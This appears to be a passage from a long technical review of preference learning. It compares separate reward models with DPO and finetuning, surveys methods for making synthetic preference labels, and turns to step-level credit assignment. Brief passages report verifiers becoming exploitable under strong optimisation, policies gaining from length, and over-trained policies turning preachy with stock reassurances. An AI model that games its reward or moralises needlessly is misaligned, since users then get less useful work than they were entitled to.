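If 10 of 1,000 features matter, $k \log d$ is about 69. Ignoring constants, the reward model would need about one-fourteenth as many comparisons as DPO for the same error. DPO loses the advantage because the right probability for an early token depends on both the reward and what the starting model is likely to write next. Even if only 10 features determine the reward, that probability can depend on all 1,000.

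The proof covers only responses two tokens long. The fast rate requires a method that directly restricts the number of features. For the computationally efficient alternative, the guaranteed error shrinks only with the square root of $n$. The lower bound on DPO's error applies only when $n$ is at least about $d^2$, which is a million comparisons in this example, so it doesn't apply to a group with 500.

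Their experiments come closer. Using a 774-million-parameter model and between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons of which answers were better or safer, they found that separate reward models outperformed the scorers implied by DPO as the data shrank. This is the most direct support for the premise at something like the group's scale, although the model was very small by current standards.

In one experiment, Shi and colleagues found that training a reward model first worked less well than DPO. They trained only the last part of the reward model but the whole policy. The weak reward model lost information that reinforcement learning couldn't recover, as expected from the original objection. When they used a perfect reward model and froze half of the policy's layers, the two-stage method did better than DPO.

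These results concern preference pairs. For imitation, *Learn from What We HAVE* (2025), a paper on using a verifier to choose among an agent's proposed actions, summarises an earlier theoretical result. When $n$ expert demonstrations vary in style, the shortfall of a policy that imitates them shrinks no faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$. The error of a verifier trained on the same data, with a reward attached to each example, shrinks in proportion to $H/n$, where $H$ is the length of the task. The verifier is therefore more data-efficient in the long run, since a tenfold improvement takes 10 times the data for the verifier and at least 100 times for the imitator. With few examples and a long task, though, $H/n$ can be the larger of the two, so this result doesn't settle which is better when data is scarce either.

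### Judging unfamiliar outputs

During reinforcement learning, the policy starts to write text unlike anything the experts judged, and the reward model has to rank it correctly. Swamy and colleagues compared three scorers built from the same language model: a separate reward model, a policy trained to act as a scorer without a reference model, and a policy trained with DPO. On held-out human comparisons, the separate reward model was the most accurate and the DPO policy the least. The researchers then used each scorer to pick the best of N new summaries. As N grew, the ranking of the scorers by their results came to match their ranking by accuracy.

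The differences are larger when the test data differs from the training data. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained separate reward models and DPO scorers on one preference dataset and tested them on five others. On data like the training set, the separate reward model was more accurate in 52% of the comparisons. On the other datasets it was more accurate in over 90%, though by small margins, with the DPO scorers 3% less accurate on average and 7% at worst.

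The small margins still affected training. The researchers ran two further rounds of DPO on a model with 2 billion parameters, using one scorer or the other to label its new responses. After the first round, the model's responses beat GPT-4's 10.1% of the time. The further rounds raised this to 13.9% with labels from the separate reward model and to 11.1% with labels from the DPO scorer.

The generation-verification gap doesn't explain this, because a DPO policy can evidently learn to rank responses without learning to produce good ones. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave a 1-billion-parameter model a task where writing is believed to be much harder than checking. The model had to find a route through a graph that visits every point once and returns to the start. On new graphs, the DPO-style scorer picked the valid route 99.3%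 of the time, slightly more than the separate reward model's 98.0%, but it couldn't write a single valid route.

That result supports the premise that scoring is easier to learn than writing, because the same training data taught the model to score almost perfectly but didn't teach it to write at all. Razin and colleagues reject this gap as the reason why DPO policies make less accurate scorers, but say it may still explain why policies trained through a reward model do better than policies trained with DPO.

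The researchers' own explanation is that DPO scorers depend too much on exact wording. A separate reward model computes its score from the language model's internal state after reading the whole response, and paraphrases produce similar states. A DPO scorer adds up the log probabilities of particular tokens, so raising the score of one phrase can lower the score of another with the same meaning. In a simple test, the researchers trained both kinds to prefer agreement with a statement over disagreement. Both were 100% accurate on the original responses. On paraphrases, the separate reward models stayed at 100%, while the DPO-style scorers fell to about 2%.

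On more realistic data, the results depended on what had changed. These are average accuracies for six models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters:

| Training data | Test data | Separate reward model | DPO-style scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same kind | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | Same kind | 97.1% | 97.2% |
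| Maths | Maths in a different form | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Separate reward models generalised much better than DPO-style scorers to new wording, but not to new subjects. Those trained on chat were 10 points worse than the DPO-style scorers at judging maths and code, and those trained on maths did no better than chance on anything else.

The wording result is encouraging for the research group because labels on the strong model's plans could still be useful for scoring the policy's plans, which will express similar ideas in different words. But the results on new subjects suggest that a reward model trained on machine learning plans may score medical plans inaccurately.

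### When the best responses are rare

A more accurate scorer doesn't guarantee a better policy. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, asked when training on the policy's own attempts helps, if a reward model fitted to a fixed dataset has to score them. They compared reinforcement learning, DPO-style methods and supervised finetuning on preferred responses, using problems that ranged from toy examples to standard preference datasets.

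Supervised finetuning on a fixed dataset could work well if the starting policy often wrote the highest-scoring responses. If it rarely wrote them, training on responses newly sampled from the policy usually helped, and so did lowering the probability of bad responses, which reinforcement learning and DPO do but supervised finetuning doesn't.

Suppose the experts like plans that include a pilot study, and 1 in 200 of the policy's plans has one. About 4% of batches of eight plans will then contain such a plan. Whenever one appears and scores well, reinforcement learning makes such plans slightly more common. Once they make up 1 plan in 20, about a third of batches contain one, and learning speeds up. A fixed set of 1,000 plans would contain about five plans with pilot studies, however long the group trained on it.

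Tajwar and colleagues also describe a difference in the methods' objectives. Supervised finetuning is meant to raise the probability of every good response in the data, so its effect on each one is small. Reinforcement learning can concentrate probability on a few kinds of good response and drop the rest. This moves probability away from bad responses faster but makes the model's output somewhat less varied.

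This finding limits the case for reward models on synthetic data. If the strong model both writes the plans and supplies the preferences, the plans it rates highest are probably ones it already writes often. Tajwar and colleagues cite a concurrent study of model-generated data in which the methods performed about equally well under those conditions. The group has more to gain from a reward model if its experts want something the strong model can recognise but seldom writes.

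### When the rules change after training

All the experiments above used learned reward models. The best-known evidence that reinforcement learning generalises better than imitation comes from tasks whose answers a program can check. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained an 11-billion-parameter model on two tasks and then changed the tasks' rules.

One task was a card game in which the model had to combine four numbers to make 24. The jack, queen and king each counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The other task was street navigation, which used compass directions in training and instructions such as "left" and "slightly right" in the test. Each task had a text version and an image version. The table shows the success rate under the new rules. For navigation, this is the share of individual steps the model got right.

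| Task under new rules | Starting model | After reinforcement learning | After supervised finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards, images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

Reinforcement learning produced modest gains, and finetuning nearly destroyed the model's ability to navigate. Chu and colleagues still needed some finetuning before reinforcement learning so that the model would write its answers in a stable format.

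Later work has traced much of the failure to the finetuning data. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reproduced the failure on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. In the Sokoban training data, the moves were always called "up", "down", "left" and "right". When the prompt introduced new names for them, the finetuned models kept using the old ones. The researchers then built a version of the test that showed the new names but accepted the old ones, and the models did about as well as on the original puzzle. The models had learned to solve the puzzle but also to ignore the move names in the prompt, which never varied in training.

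The researchers fixed this by using random words as the names of the moves during training and stating their meanings in each prompt. The finetuned models then handled new names well. Adding demonstrations with written-out reasoning helped them with larger grids and extra boxes, and the combination matched or beat reinforcement learning on these tasks. To get the reasoning, the researchers first trained a model on the same tasks by reinforcement learning, then kept only its correct answers.

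The amount of finetuning data also matters. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths problems and tested it on 12 other kinds of reasoning task. Reinforcement learning raised its average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. Finetuning on one correct solution per problem, around 15,000 in all, did less well. But reinforcement learning had used eight attempts per problem, so the researchers increased the finetuning data to match. Finetuning on 39,000 correct solutions came close to reinforcement learning's score, and adding 98,000 incorrect ones equalled it, perhaps because many wrong solutions contain sound steps.

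The best mixture, with 90% of its solutions from the model trained by reinforcement learning and 10% from a larger model, did better than reinforcement learning. Training only on a larger model's solutions generalised worse, at least with one solution per problem, which suggests that a policy learns more easily from text like its own.

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) argues that many comparisons of training methods fail to separate the effect of the method from differences in optimisation, data quality and the capability of the base model. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning generalises better in models that process images and text, and proposes filtering the finetuning data to narrow the difference.

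The claim that "SFT memorizes" is therefore too strong. Models finetuned on varied and plentiful demonstrations can generalise as well as models trained with reinforcement learning, and sometimes better. However, the most successful demonstrations came largely from models that had already been trained with reinforcement learning against a reliable checker, which the research group doesn't have.

These experiments also provide little evidence for or against the second premise. Chu and colleagues and their critics all used a program to decide which answers were right, so no model had to learn to score. Their results concern what a policy can learn from correct scores. Only the experiments with learned reward models address whether a few hundred judgments are enough to teach a model to score correctly.

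### When judging is as hard as writing

Scoring should be no easier to learn than writing when a judge would need to know the answer already. Someone who doesn't know when a treaty was signed can't tell which of two dates is correct. The ROUGE-L test was such a case, and it also shows that a score can be easy to compute but hard to learn. A few lines of code can count the words that match a reference text, but a reward model that sees only preferences has to infer a different reference text for every post.

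The advantage of training a reward model should also disappear when the output is very short. If a policy must forecast the probability of an event, judging whether 70% is better than 40% takes the same knowledge as making the forecast. Reinforcement learning has no long sequence of choices to work out, so a reward model doesn't reduce the number of judgments needed. The two-word summaries were close to this case.

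In other cases, the flaws in a long output are hard to find. An argument may depend on one false assumption, and finding it can require redoing most of the work. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) argues that accurate verifiers that are cheap to run and hard to exploit exist only in formal settings such as proof checking, running code and games with fixed rules. Elsewhere, human raters, reward models and language model judges become exploitable if the optimisation is strong enough.

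The paper simulates how much an imperfect verifier reduces the gain from best-of-N. When a verifier's scores correlate with true quality at $\rho$, best-of-N captures a fraction $\rho$ of the improvement that a perfect verifier would give. With a correlation of 0.5 and 4,096 samples, the simulated verifier achieved 50.2% of that improvement. Taking more samples doesn't raise the fraction. The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the correlation holds among the highest-scoring outputs.

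Some qualities of a research plan are easier to judge than others. A reader can quickly notice a missing control group or a sample that is too small. Judging whether the central idea is likely to work may be as hard as coming up with a good one, and sometimes nobody can tell without running the experiment. A reward model trained on 500 comparisons could plausibly learn to judge the easier qualities, and the policy would then improve mainly in those.

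The group can check this before it starts reinforcement learning. It could set aside 100 expert comparisons, train reward models on 100, 200 and 400 of the others, and measure how accurately each model predicts the experts' choices in those it set aside. With 100 test comparisons, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish a reward model that is right 70% of the time from one that is guessing, but not from one that is right 65% of the time. If accuracy stays near 50% even with 400 training comparisons, the experts' preferences are too hard to learn from so few labels, and the group would need synthetic labels that already agree with its experts.

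## How synthetic preference data is made, and how good the reward models are

The argument's third premise is that synthetic data can teach a reward model most of what it needs, leaving trusted feedback to correct it. Synthetic preference data replaces the probability that a person prefers response A to response B with the probability that a model does. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) raises the questions of how closely the model's preferences match people's and how any bias affects the policy trained on them. The answers depend on how developers make the data, because some methods tend to produce wrong labels and others produce responses unlike the policy's.

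### Asking a model which response is better

The simplest method keeps the usual procedure but replaces the human rater with a language model. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used it to train an assistant to avoid harmful answers:

1. The researchers wrote 16 principles. One asks for the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".
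2. A finetuned model wrote two answers to a prompt meant to provoke harmful behaviour.
3. Another model read the conversation, a randomly chosen principle and both answers, laid out as a multiple-choice question.
4. The researchers used the probabilities it gave to options A and B as the label, so a label might be 70% for A and 30% for B.
5. They trained a reward model on these labels, then trained the policy against it with reinforcement learning.

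The model labelled all 182,831 harmlessness comparisons and people labelled 135,296 helpfulness comparisons, so about 57% of the labels were synthetic. The only human guidance on harm was the principles and a few worked examples. Labels expressed as probabilities worked much better than all-or-nothing ones. When the labelling model reasoned before choosing, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0% or 100%, and the researchers got better results by limiting them to between 40% and 60%.

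Crowdworkers found the resulting policy more harmless than either one trained on human labels for harm or one that had only been finetuned on self-revised answers. The comparison with human labels is not quite fair, because those labels came from a period when raters tended to reward evasive answers, whereas the crowdworkers who judged the final policies were told to prefer answers that engaged with the question. Policies trained for too long became preachy and added stock reassurances to most of their answers to hostile prompts.

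*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) tested reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) more cleanly. A large language model relabelled the pairs in existing datasets of human comparisons, and the researchers trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels. The labelling model wrote out its reasoning before choosing, and it received each pair in both orders because models often favour the response in a particular position. It agreed with the human label on 78% of summary pairs. Human raters agree with each other on 73% to 77% of summary pairs, but the model's figure covers only pairs where the human rater was confident.

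The table shows how accurately each reward model predicted held-out human preferences, and how people rated the final policies. For summaries and helpful dialogue, the policy result is how often people preferred the policy to a finetuned baseline. For harmless dialogue, it is the share of answers that people rated harmless. The baseline's share was 64%.

| Task | Reward model, human labels | Reward model, AI labels | Policy, human labels | Policy, AI labels |
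|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 79.3% | 74.2% | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful dialogue | 76.0% | 67.8% | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless dialogue | 72.1% | 69.7% | 76% | 88% |

The reward models trained on AI labels were less accurate on every task than those trained on human labels, but the policies trained with them did about as well on two tasks and better on the third. Accuracy on held-out pairs is therefore an imperfect guide to a reward model's usefulness. In another test, labels from a simpler prompt produced a more accurate reward model (77.9% against 74.2%) but a worse policy. Part of the policies' advantage over the baseline came from longer summaries. Correcting for length lowered their win rates to 61% with human labels and 59% with AI labels.

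This is good evidence that AI labels can replace ordinary human ones. It is weaker evidence about how reward modelling compares with imitation, because the baseline for summaries was trained on summaries written by humans, not by the large model.

Lee and colleagues also tried leaving out the reward model. During reinforcement learning, a small language model scored each of the policy's outputs from 1 to 10, and this score served as the reward. In 60% of comparisons, people preferred the resulting summaries to those of a policy trained with a reward model that had learned from the same small model's labels. The researchers suggest that a reward model loses some of the labeller's judgment when it learns from the labels, and that it becomes less accurate as the policy changes.

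That result is awkward for the research group. A strong model could grade 100,000 plans for under $1,000, at less than one cent per judgment. Saving money on grading is therefore a weak reason to train a reward model. A better reason is that a reward model can be trained on the experts' 500 judgments, while a fixed grader can use only what fits into its instructions.

### Deciding in advance which response is worse

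A model that compares two responses can pick the wrong one. Developers can avoid that step by producing a pair in which they already have reason to think one response is better. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback*, relied on the fact that larger models with more examples in their prompts usually write better answers. Their system, ALMoST, works as follows:

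1. A 30-billion-parameter model writes 10,000 user questions, starting from ten that people wrote.
2. Five set-ups answer each question, ranging from the 30-billion-parameter model with carefully written examples to a 7-billion-parameter model with a single example.
3. The researchers assume that the answers rank in the order of the set-ups.
4. Filters remove doubtful pairs, such as those whose supposedly better answer is suspiciously short, or where a reward model trained on a question-and-answer website disagrees with the ranking.
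5. A reward model trains on the 13,000 pairs that remain.

The assumption fails whenever the small model writes the better answer. These errors made training unstable until the data was filtered, after which the reward model reached about 90% of the accuracy of one trained on human labels. That figure overstates how close the two models are, because guessing already gets half the pairs right. For example, if the human-trained model scored 72%, the other would score about 65%, which is only two-thirds of the human-trained model's improvement over guessing.

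ALMoST is also one of the few projects to use synthetic data both to train a reward model and to finetune a policy directly. Kim and colleagues used the reward model to pick the best of four answers at each turn of simulated conversations, finetuned a policy on about 20,000 of the results, and then ran reinforcement learning. On 221 questions about which of two answers is more helpful, honest or harmless, the finetuned policy chose correctly 67.8% of the time. Reinforcement learning raised this to 68.8%, a difference of about two questions. On a test of resisting common misconceptions, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 31.5% to 38.0%. The reward model scored 76.0% and 54.8% on the two tests, so it recognised good answers much better than either policy, and reinforcement learning passed on only part of that ability.

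Other methods use one model and change its instructions. In RLCD (reinforcement learning from contrast distillation), the model answers the same prompt twice, once under an instruction to be, say, harmless and once under an instruction to be harmful. The first answer automatically counts as the better one. Shen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *RMBoost*, change only one of the two responses:

1. The model writes a response in the ordinary way.
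2. The developers decide whether the second response should be better or worse.
3. The model rewrites the first response to fit, guided by a list of qualities such as accuracy, coverage and relevance.
4. The developers can then have a model check the pair and discard it if the difference isn't clear.

The research group could ask the strong model to take a sound plan and remove its control group, or make its sample too small. The researchers would then know which plan was worse without consulting an expert. But planted flaws may be more obvious than those in the policy's own plans. A reward model might learn to detect when a control group is missing, but not when it differs from the treated group in some important way.

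Shen and colleagues describe the trade-off mathematically. Training on synthetic pairs is equivalent to training on human-labelled pairs in which each example has a weight:

$$\beta = \frac{P_{\text{synthetic}}(x, A, B, \text{label})}{P_{\text{human}}(x, A, B, \text{label})}$$

If every weight is 1, meaning each example is as common in the synthetic data as in expert data, the synthetic data introduces no bias. Suppose 99% of experts would prefer plan A to plan B, and a labelling model reports the wrong preference 10% of the time. The label "B is better" would appear 1% of the time in expert data and about 10.8% of the time in the synthetic data, so that mistaken example gets a weight of 10.8. These errors largely disappear when the label is known in advance, for example because a model was told to make a plan worse, but the responses become unrepresentative. If that instruction makes a response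 20 times as likely as in ordinary use, the response gets a weight of 20.

RLCD alters both responses, whereas RMBoost leaves the first unchanged, so only the second is unrepresentative. Shen and colleagues found that RMBoost's pairs produced more accurate reward models than other synthetic methods on question answering, general instructions and summaries. The policies trained with those reward models also won more comparisons.

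### Extending a set of human labels

If developers already have some human comparisons, they can train a first reward model on them and let it label more pairs. This is called self-training, and its obvious weakness is that the first model's mistakes become training data for the second. Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024), in *West-of-N*, reduce the problem by keeping only extreme cases (the name combines "best" and "worst"):

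1. Train a base model on the available comparisons.
2. For each new prompt, sample N responses from the policy.
3. Use the base model to find the best and the worst of them.
4. Add that pair to the data, optionally dropping pairs about which the base model is unsure.
5. Train a new reward model on the original and added pairs together.

Choosing between two similar summaries is hard, but the best of 64 is very likely better than the worst. Pace and colleagues prove a version of this: if the base model's predicted preference probabilities are always within $\epsilon$ of the true ones, then as the number of candidates N grows, the chosen pair's label has at least a $1 - 2\epsilon$ chance of being correct. The base model must predict at least $1 - \epsilon$ for a pair on which people would all agree. The pair it selects has a prediction at least that high, and the true probability is at most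 $\epsilon$ lower than the prediction. If $\epsilon$ is 0.1, at least 80% of the labels would be correct.

The guarantee holds only if the error stays small on every response, including unusual ones. Searching many samples for an extreme score tends to pick out the responses that the base model misjudges most. Pace and colleagues saw no sign of this problem with up to 64 samples.

They tested the method on summaries, starting with half of a dataset of 64,000 human comparisons. For the last column, a separate model trained on held-out human preferences compared the summary the reward model chose from 64 with an ordinary one from the policy.

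| Training data | Accuracy on human comparisons | Win rate of chosen summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the human labels | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| Plus pairs of two random summaries | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| Plus the best of 64 and a random one | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| Plus the best and worst of 64 | 72.5% | 90.4% |

Plain self-training made the reward model slightly worse. Pairing the best response with the worst improved its accuracy by more than the roughly 1% that typically comes from doubling the human data. The largest gain in the experiments was 2.3%.

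The added pairs contain no new human judgments, so the improvement must come from better use of the old ones. The added pairs most likely helped because their summaries came from the policy. The summaries in the human dataset came from elsewhere, and the policy was orders of magnitude less likely to write them. When the researchers repeated the process after reinforcement learning, with new samples from the improved policy, the reward model became less accurate on the old human comparisons but better at picking out the policy's best summaries.

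Pace and colleagues started from about 32,000 human comparisons, far more than the research group's 500. The gains were smaller when the base model was less accurate, which suggests that a base model trained on the group's 500 comparisons would be a poor starting point. But Pace and colleagues also tried starting from pairs labelled by a language model, and this worked about as well as starting from human labels. The group could therefore begin with the strong model's labels, use West-of-N to extend them to the policy's plans, and save its experts for checking the results.

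### Training a reward model to give reasons

A preference label says which response is better but not why. A language model can supply the missing explanation, either as a written critique for the reward model to read or as reasoning for it to imitate. Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, had a model learn from its own reasoning:

1. An 8-billion-parameter model reads a prompt and two responses, reasons about them in writing and chooses one.
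2. The researchers sample several such judgments and compare each choice with the known label.
3. They pair reasoning that led to the right choice with reasoning that led to the wrong one.
4. They use DPO to make the first kind more likely and the second less likely.
5. In use, the model judges each pair 32 times and takes a majority vote.

This method is likely to accept, as good examples, some reasoning that looks sound but contains a false step and reaches the right answer by luck. It compares only the final choice with the label, and a guess between two options is right half the time.

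The first test used UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4, not people. On prompts like those in training, the reasoning model agreed with these labels 73.9% of the time, about the same as a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on the same data. Without training, the 8-billion-parameter model agreed with them 67.8% of the time. On RewardBench, a standard test with different prompts, the reasoning model scored 81.9%, higher than every reward model that didn't reason.

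The differences were much larger after training on UltraInteract, a dataset of reasoning problems in maths, code and logic. On familiar problems, ordinary reward models reached about 94% and the reasoning model 90.2%. On RewardBench's reasoning questions, which come in a different form, the Bradley-Terry model did worse than guessing, while the reasoning model scored 87.2%. The reasoning model scored 75.0% on the other RewardBench questions, slightly below the untrained model's 78.0%.

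A reward model that reasons may therefore be less prone to the poor generalisation to new subjects that Razin and colleagues found. It takes more compute to run, since each judgment requires 32 written arguments.

In the same experiment, Mahan and colleagues also finetuned the model directly, using only the reasoning that had led to right choices. It scored 67.4% on UltraFeedback, no better than before training. Both versions used data from the same model, but only the one that contrasted good and bad reasoning improved. Finetuning on GPT-4's reasoning gave a lower score, 62.6%. When GPT-4 supplied only the first round and the model then trained on its own reasoning, the score recovered to 71.7%.

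Another design, which Mahan and colleagues attribute to Ankner and colleagues, combines written reasoning with a Bradley-Terry score. It needs a separate strong model to write the reasoning used in training.

### When the labeller is weaker than the model it trains

In most of these experiments, a strong model labelled data for a weaker one. Developers training the most capable models have no stronger model to use, so it matters how useful labels from an equal or weaker model are.

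Lee and colleagues replaced the large labelling model with one the same size as the policy, and agreement with people on summaries fell from 78.0% to 62.7%. The reward model trained on the smaller model's labels was right 66.4% of the time, so it seems to have done better than the model that labelled its data, even though that model was tested only on clear-cut pairs. People preferred the final policy to the finetuned baseline 68% of the time, compared with 71% when the large model supplied the labels.

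A reward model can be more accurate than its labels if the label errors are random. Suppose experts would prefer plan A to plan B 95% of the time, and a labeller randomly reverses 20% of those preferences. The labels then favour A 77% of the time. With enough labels, the reward model still learns that A is better, although the gap between the plans' scores shrinks from 2.9 to 1.2. If the labeller instead prefers whichever plan is longer, more labels only teach the reward model to favour length more reliably.

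Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied the harder case, training large models from the GPT-4 family on labels from much smaller ones. They compared the result with the small model's accuracy and with the accuracy the large model could reach when trained on correct labels. On the comparisons used to train ChatGPT's reward model, training on the small model's labels closed only about a tenth of the gap between the two, far less than on standard language tasks. For example, if the small model were right 65% of the time and the large model could reach 75% with correct labels, the small model's labels would bring the large model to about 66%.

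Weak teachers are therefore poorly suited to teaching preference judgments. Mallen and Belrose followed up this work using questions with definite answers instead. The research group is in a better position because its strong general-purpose model is probably more capable than the policy. But that model's judgments of what makes a research plan good may differ from the experts' judgments.

### What the same money buys

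In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared human and synthetic labels bought with equal budgets, since comparing equal numbers is unrealistic when one kind costs a hundred times as much as the other. They trained three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to give helpful answers and to summarise forum posts.

An 8-billion-parameter model wrote the synthetic conversations in the voices of many invented people and ended each with two candidate replies. A 32-billion-parameter model then compared the replies 32 times, and the majority vote was used as the label. The data cost 1.02 cents per pair for helpfulness and 1.94 cents for summaries. Nearly all of the money went on judging, which cost $1,053 for helpfulness, compared with $16 for writing the conversations. A single vote would have agreed with the majority 92% of the time, so developers who accepted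 slightly noisier labels could make the data for about a twentieth of the cost.

For human data, the researchers used published datasets and estimated that collecting such data would cost $1.30 per pair, based on what an earlier project had paid its crowdworkers. Any price between $1.00 and $1.60 leads to the same conclusions. At $1.30, a budget of $1,000 buys 769 human pairs or about 98,000 synthetic ones for helpfulness.

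Most of the improvement from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars of budget for helpfulness and within the first $100 for summaries. On helpfulness, two of the models then levelled off and the third, Olmo-3-7B, got worse. Its win rate against reference answers fell from 87.6% to 79.4% when the budget rose to $1,000. Extra examples probably added little that was new, since they all came from one small writer model and one judge.

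Up to $1,000 of data from the best human dataset for helpfulness made almost no difference. At $13,000, or 10,000 pairs, the human data overtook the best synthetic result for two of the three models. On summaries, human data didn't catch up for any model. Llama-3.1-8B reached a win rate of 59% with $13,000 of human data and 72% with synthetic data. Small amounts of human data could also lower the win rate. On summaries, Qwen-2.5-7B fell from 41% to 20% after training on 230 human pairs, and needed about 6,000 pairs to recover.

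Human labels also varied in quality. One popular dataset infers preferences from votes on the forum Reddit, where a joke can get more votes than a useful answer. Every model trained on it became less helpful.

Banerjee and colleagues also divided a $13,000 budget between human and synthetic preference data, with 95% to 99% going to human data. Synthetic pairs are so cheap that even 1% of the budget buys slightly more of them than the other 99% buys human pairs. No mixture had a higher average win rate than the better of the two sources alone, and some did worse than both. On summaries, Llama-3.1-8B scored between 52% and 56% with every mixture.

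This study compares sources of data but not ways of using them. The researchers finetuned each model on the preferred responses and then applied DPO to the pairs, so no experiment used a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The finetuning stage also makes the result harder to interpret, because the preferred responses in the human datasets came from various older models and, in the Reddit case, from forum users. Synthetic data's advantage may therefore come partly from better text to imitate rather than better labels. A reward model trained on the same pairs might not show the same pattern.

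The judge was also a language model, which may share some preferences with the model that labelled the synthetic data. It agreed with two of the researchers about as often as they agreed with each other, but this check covered only 50 comparisons per task. All the models were small, and Banerjee and colleagues say a more capable writer or judge could raise the level at which synthetic data stops helping.

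The price difference is far greater for the research group. A 45-minute expert comparison might cost $100, which would buy nearly 10,000 synthetic pairs at these rates. Most of the benefit would probably come early on, and after that the group would have to improve its labels instead of adding more.

### Using human labels to guide the model's

Lee and colleagues also tried adding AI labels to a full set of human ones and found no improvement. That makes two experiments in which pooling the sources failed, and both gave expensive human labels no more weight than cheap synthetic ones. Combining sources did help Mallen and Belrose at medium budgets, perhaps because they trained on the correct labels last.

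Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, used human labels to direct the synthetic labelling. They gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources, many with labels of doubtful quality, and curated them in two stages. The first went through eight rounds and produced about a million pairs:

1. People label a set of pairs carefully, using search engines, running code and consulting language models, but making the final decision themselves.
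2. A reward model trains on pairs that language models have labelled, and the researchers test it on the human-labelled set.
3. For each human-labelled pair, the system looks for similar unlabelled pairs, and takes more of them where the reward model did badly. It takes eight if the reward model chose wrongly, four if it gave the right answer a probability of 0.6, and one if it gave 0.9.
4. Several language models label the new pairs, with the most similar human-labelled examples in their prompts.

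The second stage was automated. The system kept pairs whose existing labels agreed with the reward model and had language models judge the others. It also used a separate reward model, trained only on human-verified labels, as a check. About 26 million pairs remained.

The best reward model trained on these pairs alone has 8 billion parameters and averaged 85.8% on seven benchmarks. Adding some of the discarded pairs, with their labels reversed, raised the average to 88.6%. The best earlier open model, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8%. A version with 1.7 billion parameters averaged 75.2%. These benchmarks test reward models on fixed pairs or sets of responses. Liu and colleagues warn that models with higher scores on the most popular benchmark often do no better on the others.

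In tests on an early version of the dataset, which had 16 million pairs, curation mattered more than quantity. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the starting data didn't improve the model. Performance kept rising as curated pairs were added, and about 290,000 of them were enough to beat the previous best open model.

The researchers also measured which part of the curation helped. Starting from the same reward model, filtering new pairs with language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar human-labelled examples raised the score by 0.9 points more than using them without such examples.

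The labelling method also made a large difference. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when annotators also had a description of what a good answer to that prompt needed, and 3.2 points with search engines and other tools. This supports Shlegeris's suggestion of collecting fewer labels and spending more on each.

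Skywork-Reward-V2 is the strongest evidence for the third premise, because nearly all of its training pairs passed through the second stage without human review. It also shows how much the premise depends on human annotation. Liu and colleagues call the amount of human annotation modest, but they began with about 80,000 pairs, whereas none of these experiments began with only 500. Liu and colleagues also put all the public pairs with human labels into the first stage.

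The research group could still copy the method on a smaller scale. It could train a reward model on the strong model's labels, find the expert comparisons that the reward model gets wrong, and relabel similar plans with those comparisons in the strong model's prompt. It would need to choose the examples carefully. When Lee and colleagues put eight fixed examples in the prompt for labelling summaries, agreement with people fell from 77.4% to 69.8%, whereas the examples that helped Liu and colleagues were chosen separately for each pair. To test whether examples help with its own plans, the group could hold back some expert comparisons and check whether the strong model's labels match them more often when the other comparisons are in its prompt.

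## Scoring the steps of a long output

A reward model trained on comparisons of whole plans can score the 49,500 plans that no expert reads, so it deals with sparsity across outputs. But feedback within each plan is still sparse, because the model gives the whole text a single score. The training algorithm then has to determine which parts of the text raised or lowered that score, a problem known as credit assignment.

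Suppose a policy attempts a maths problem in ten steps. The first six are sound, the seventh drops a minus sign, and the last three carry the error through to a wrong answer. This is one of eight attempts, two of which succeed, so the average reward is 0.25. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, subtracts this average from each attempt's reward and applies the result to every token in that attempt. All ten steps of this attempt therefore get −0.25, and training makes the six sound steps less likely along with the mistake.

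Averaging over many attempts corrects this, because sound steps also occur in successful attempts, where every token gets +0.75. But if all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the policy learns nothing, as Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*.

### Labelling steps by finishing the solution

People can mark each step of a solution as right or wrong, but this is slow and needs skilled annotators. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the annotators with sampling:

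1. A model writes a step-by-step solution to a problem with a known answer.
2. Starting from the end of each step, a second model finishes the solution several times.
3. A program checks the final answer of each completion.
4. The step's label records how the completions did. A soft label is the fraction that succeeded. A hard label is 1 if any of them succeeded and 0 otherwise.
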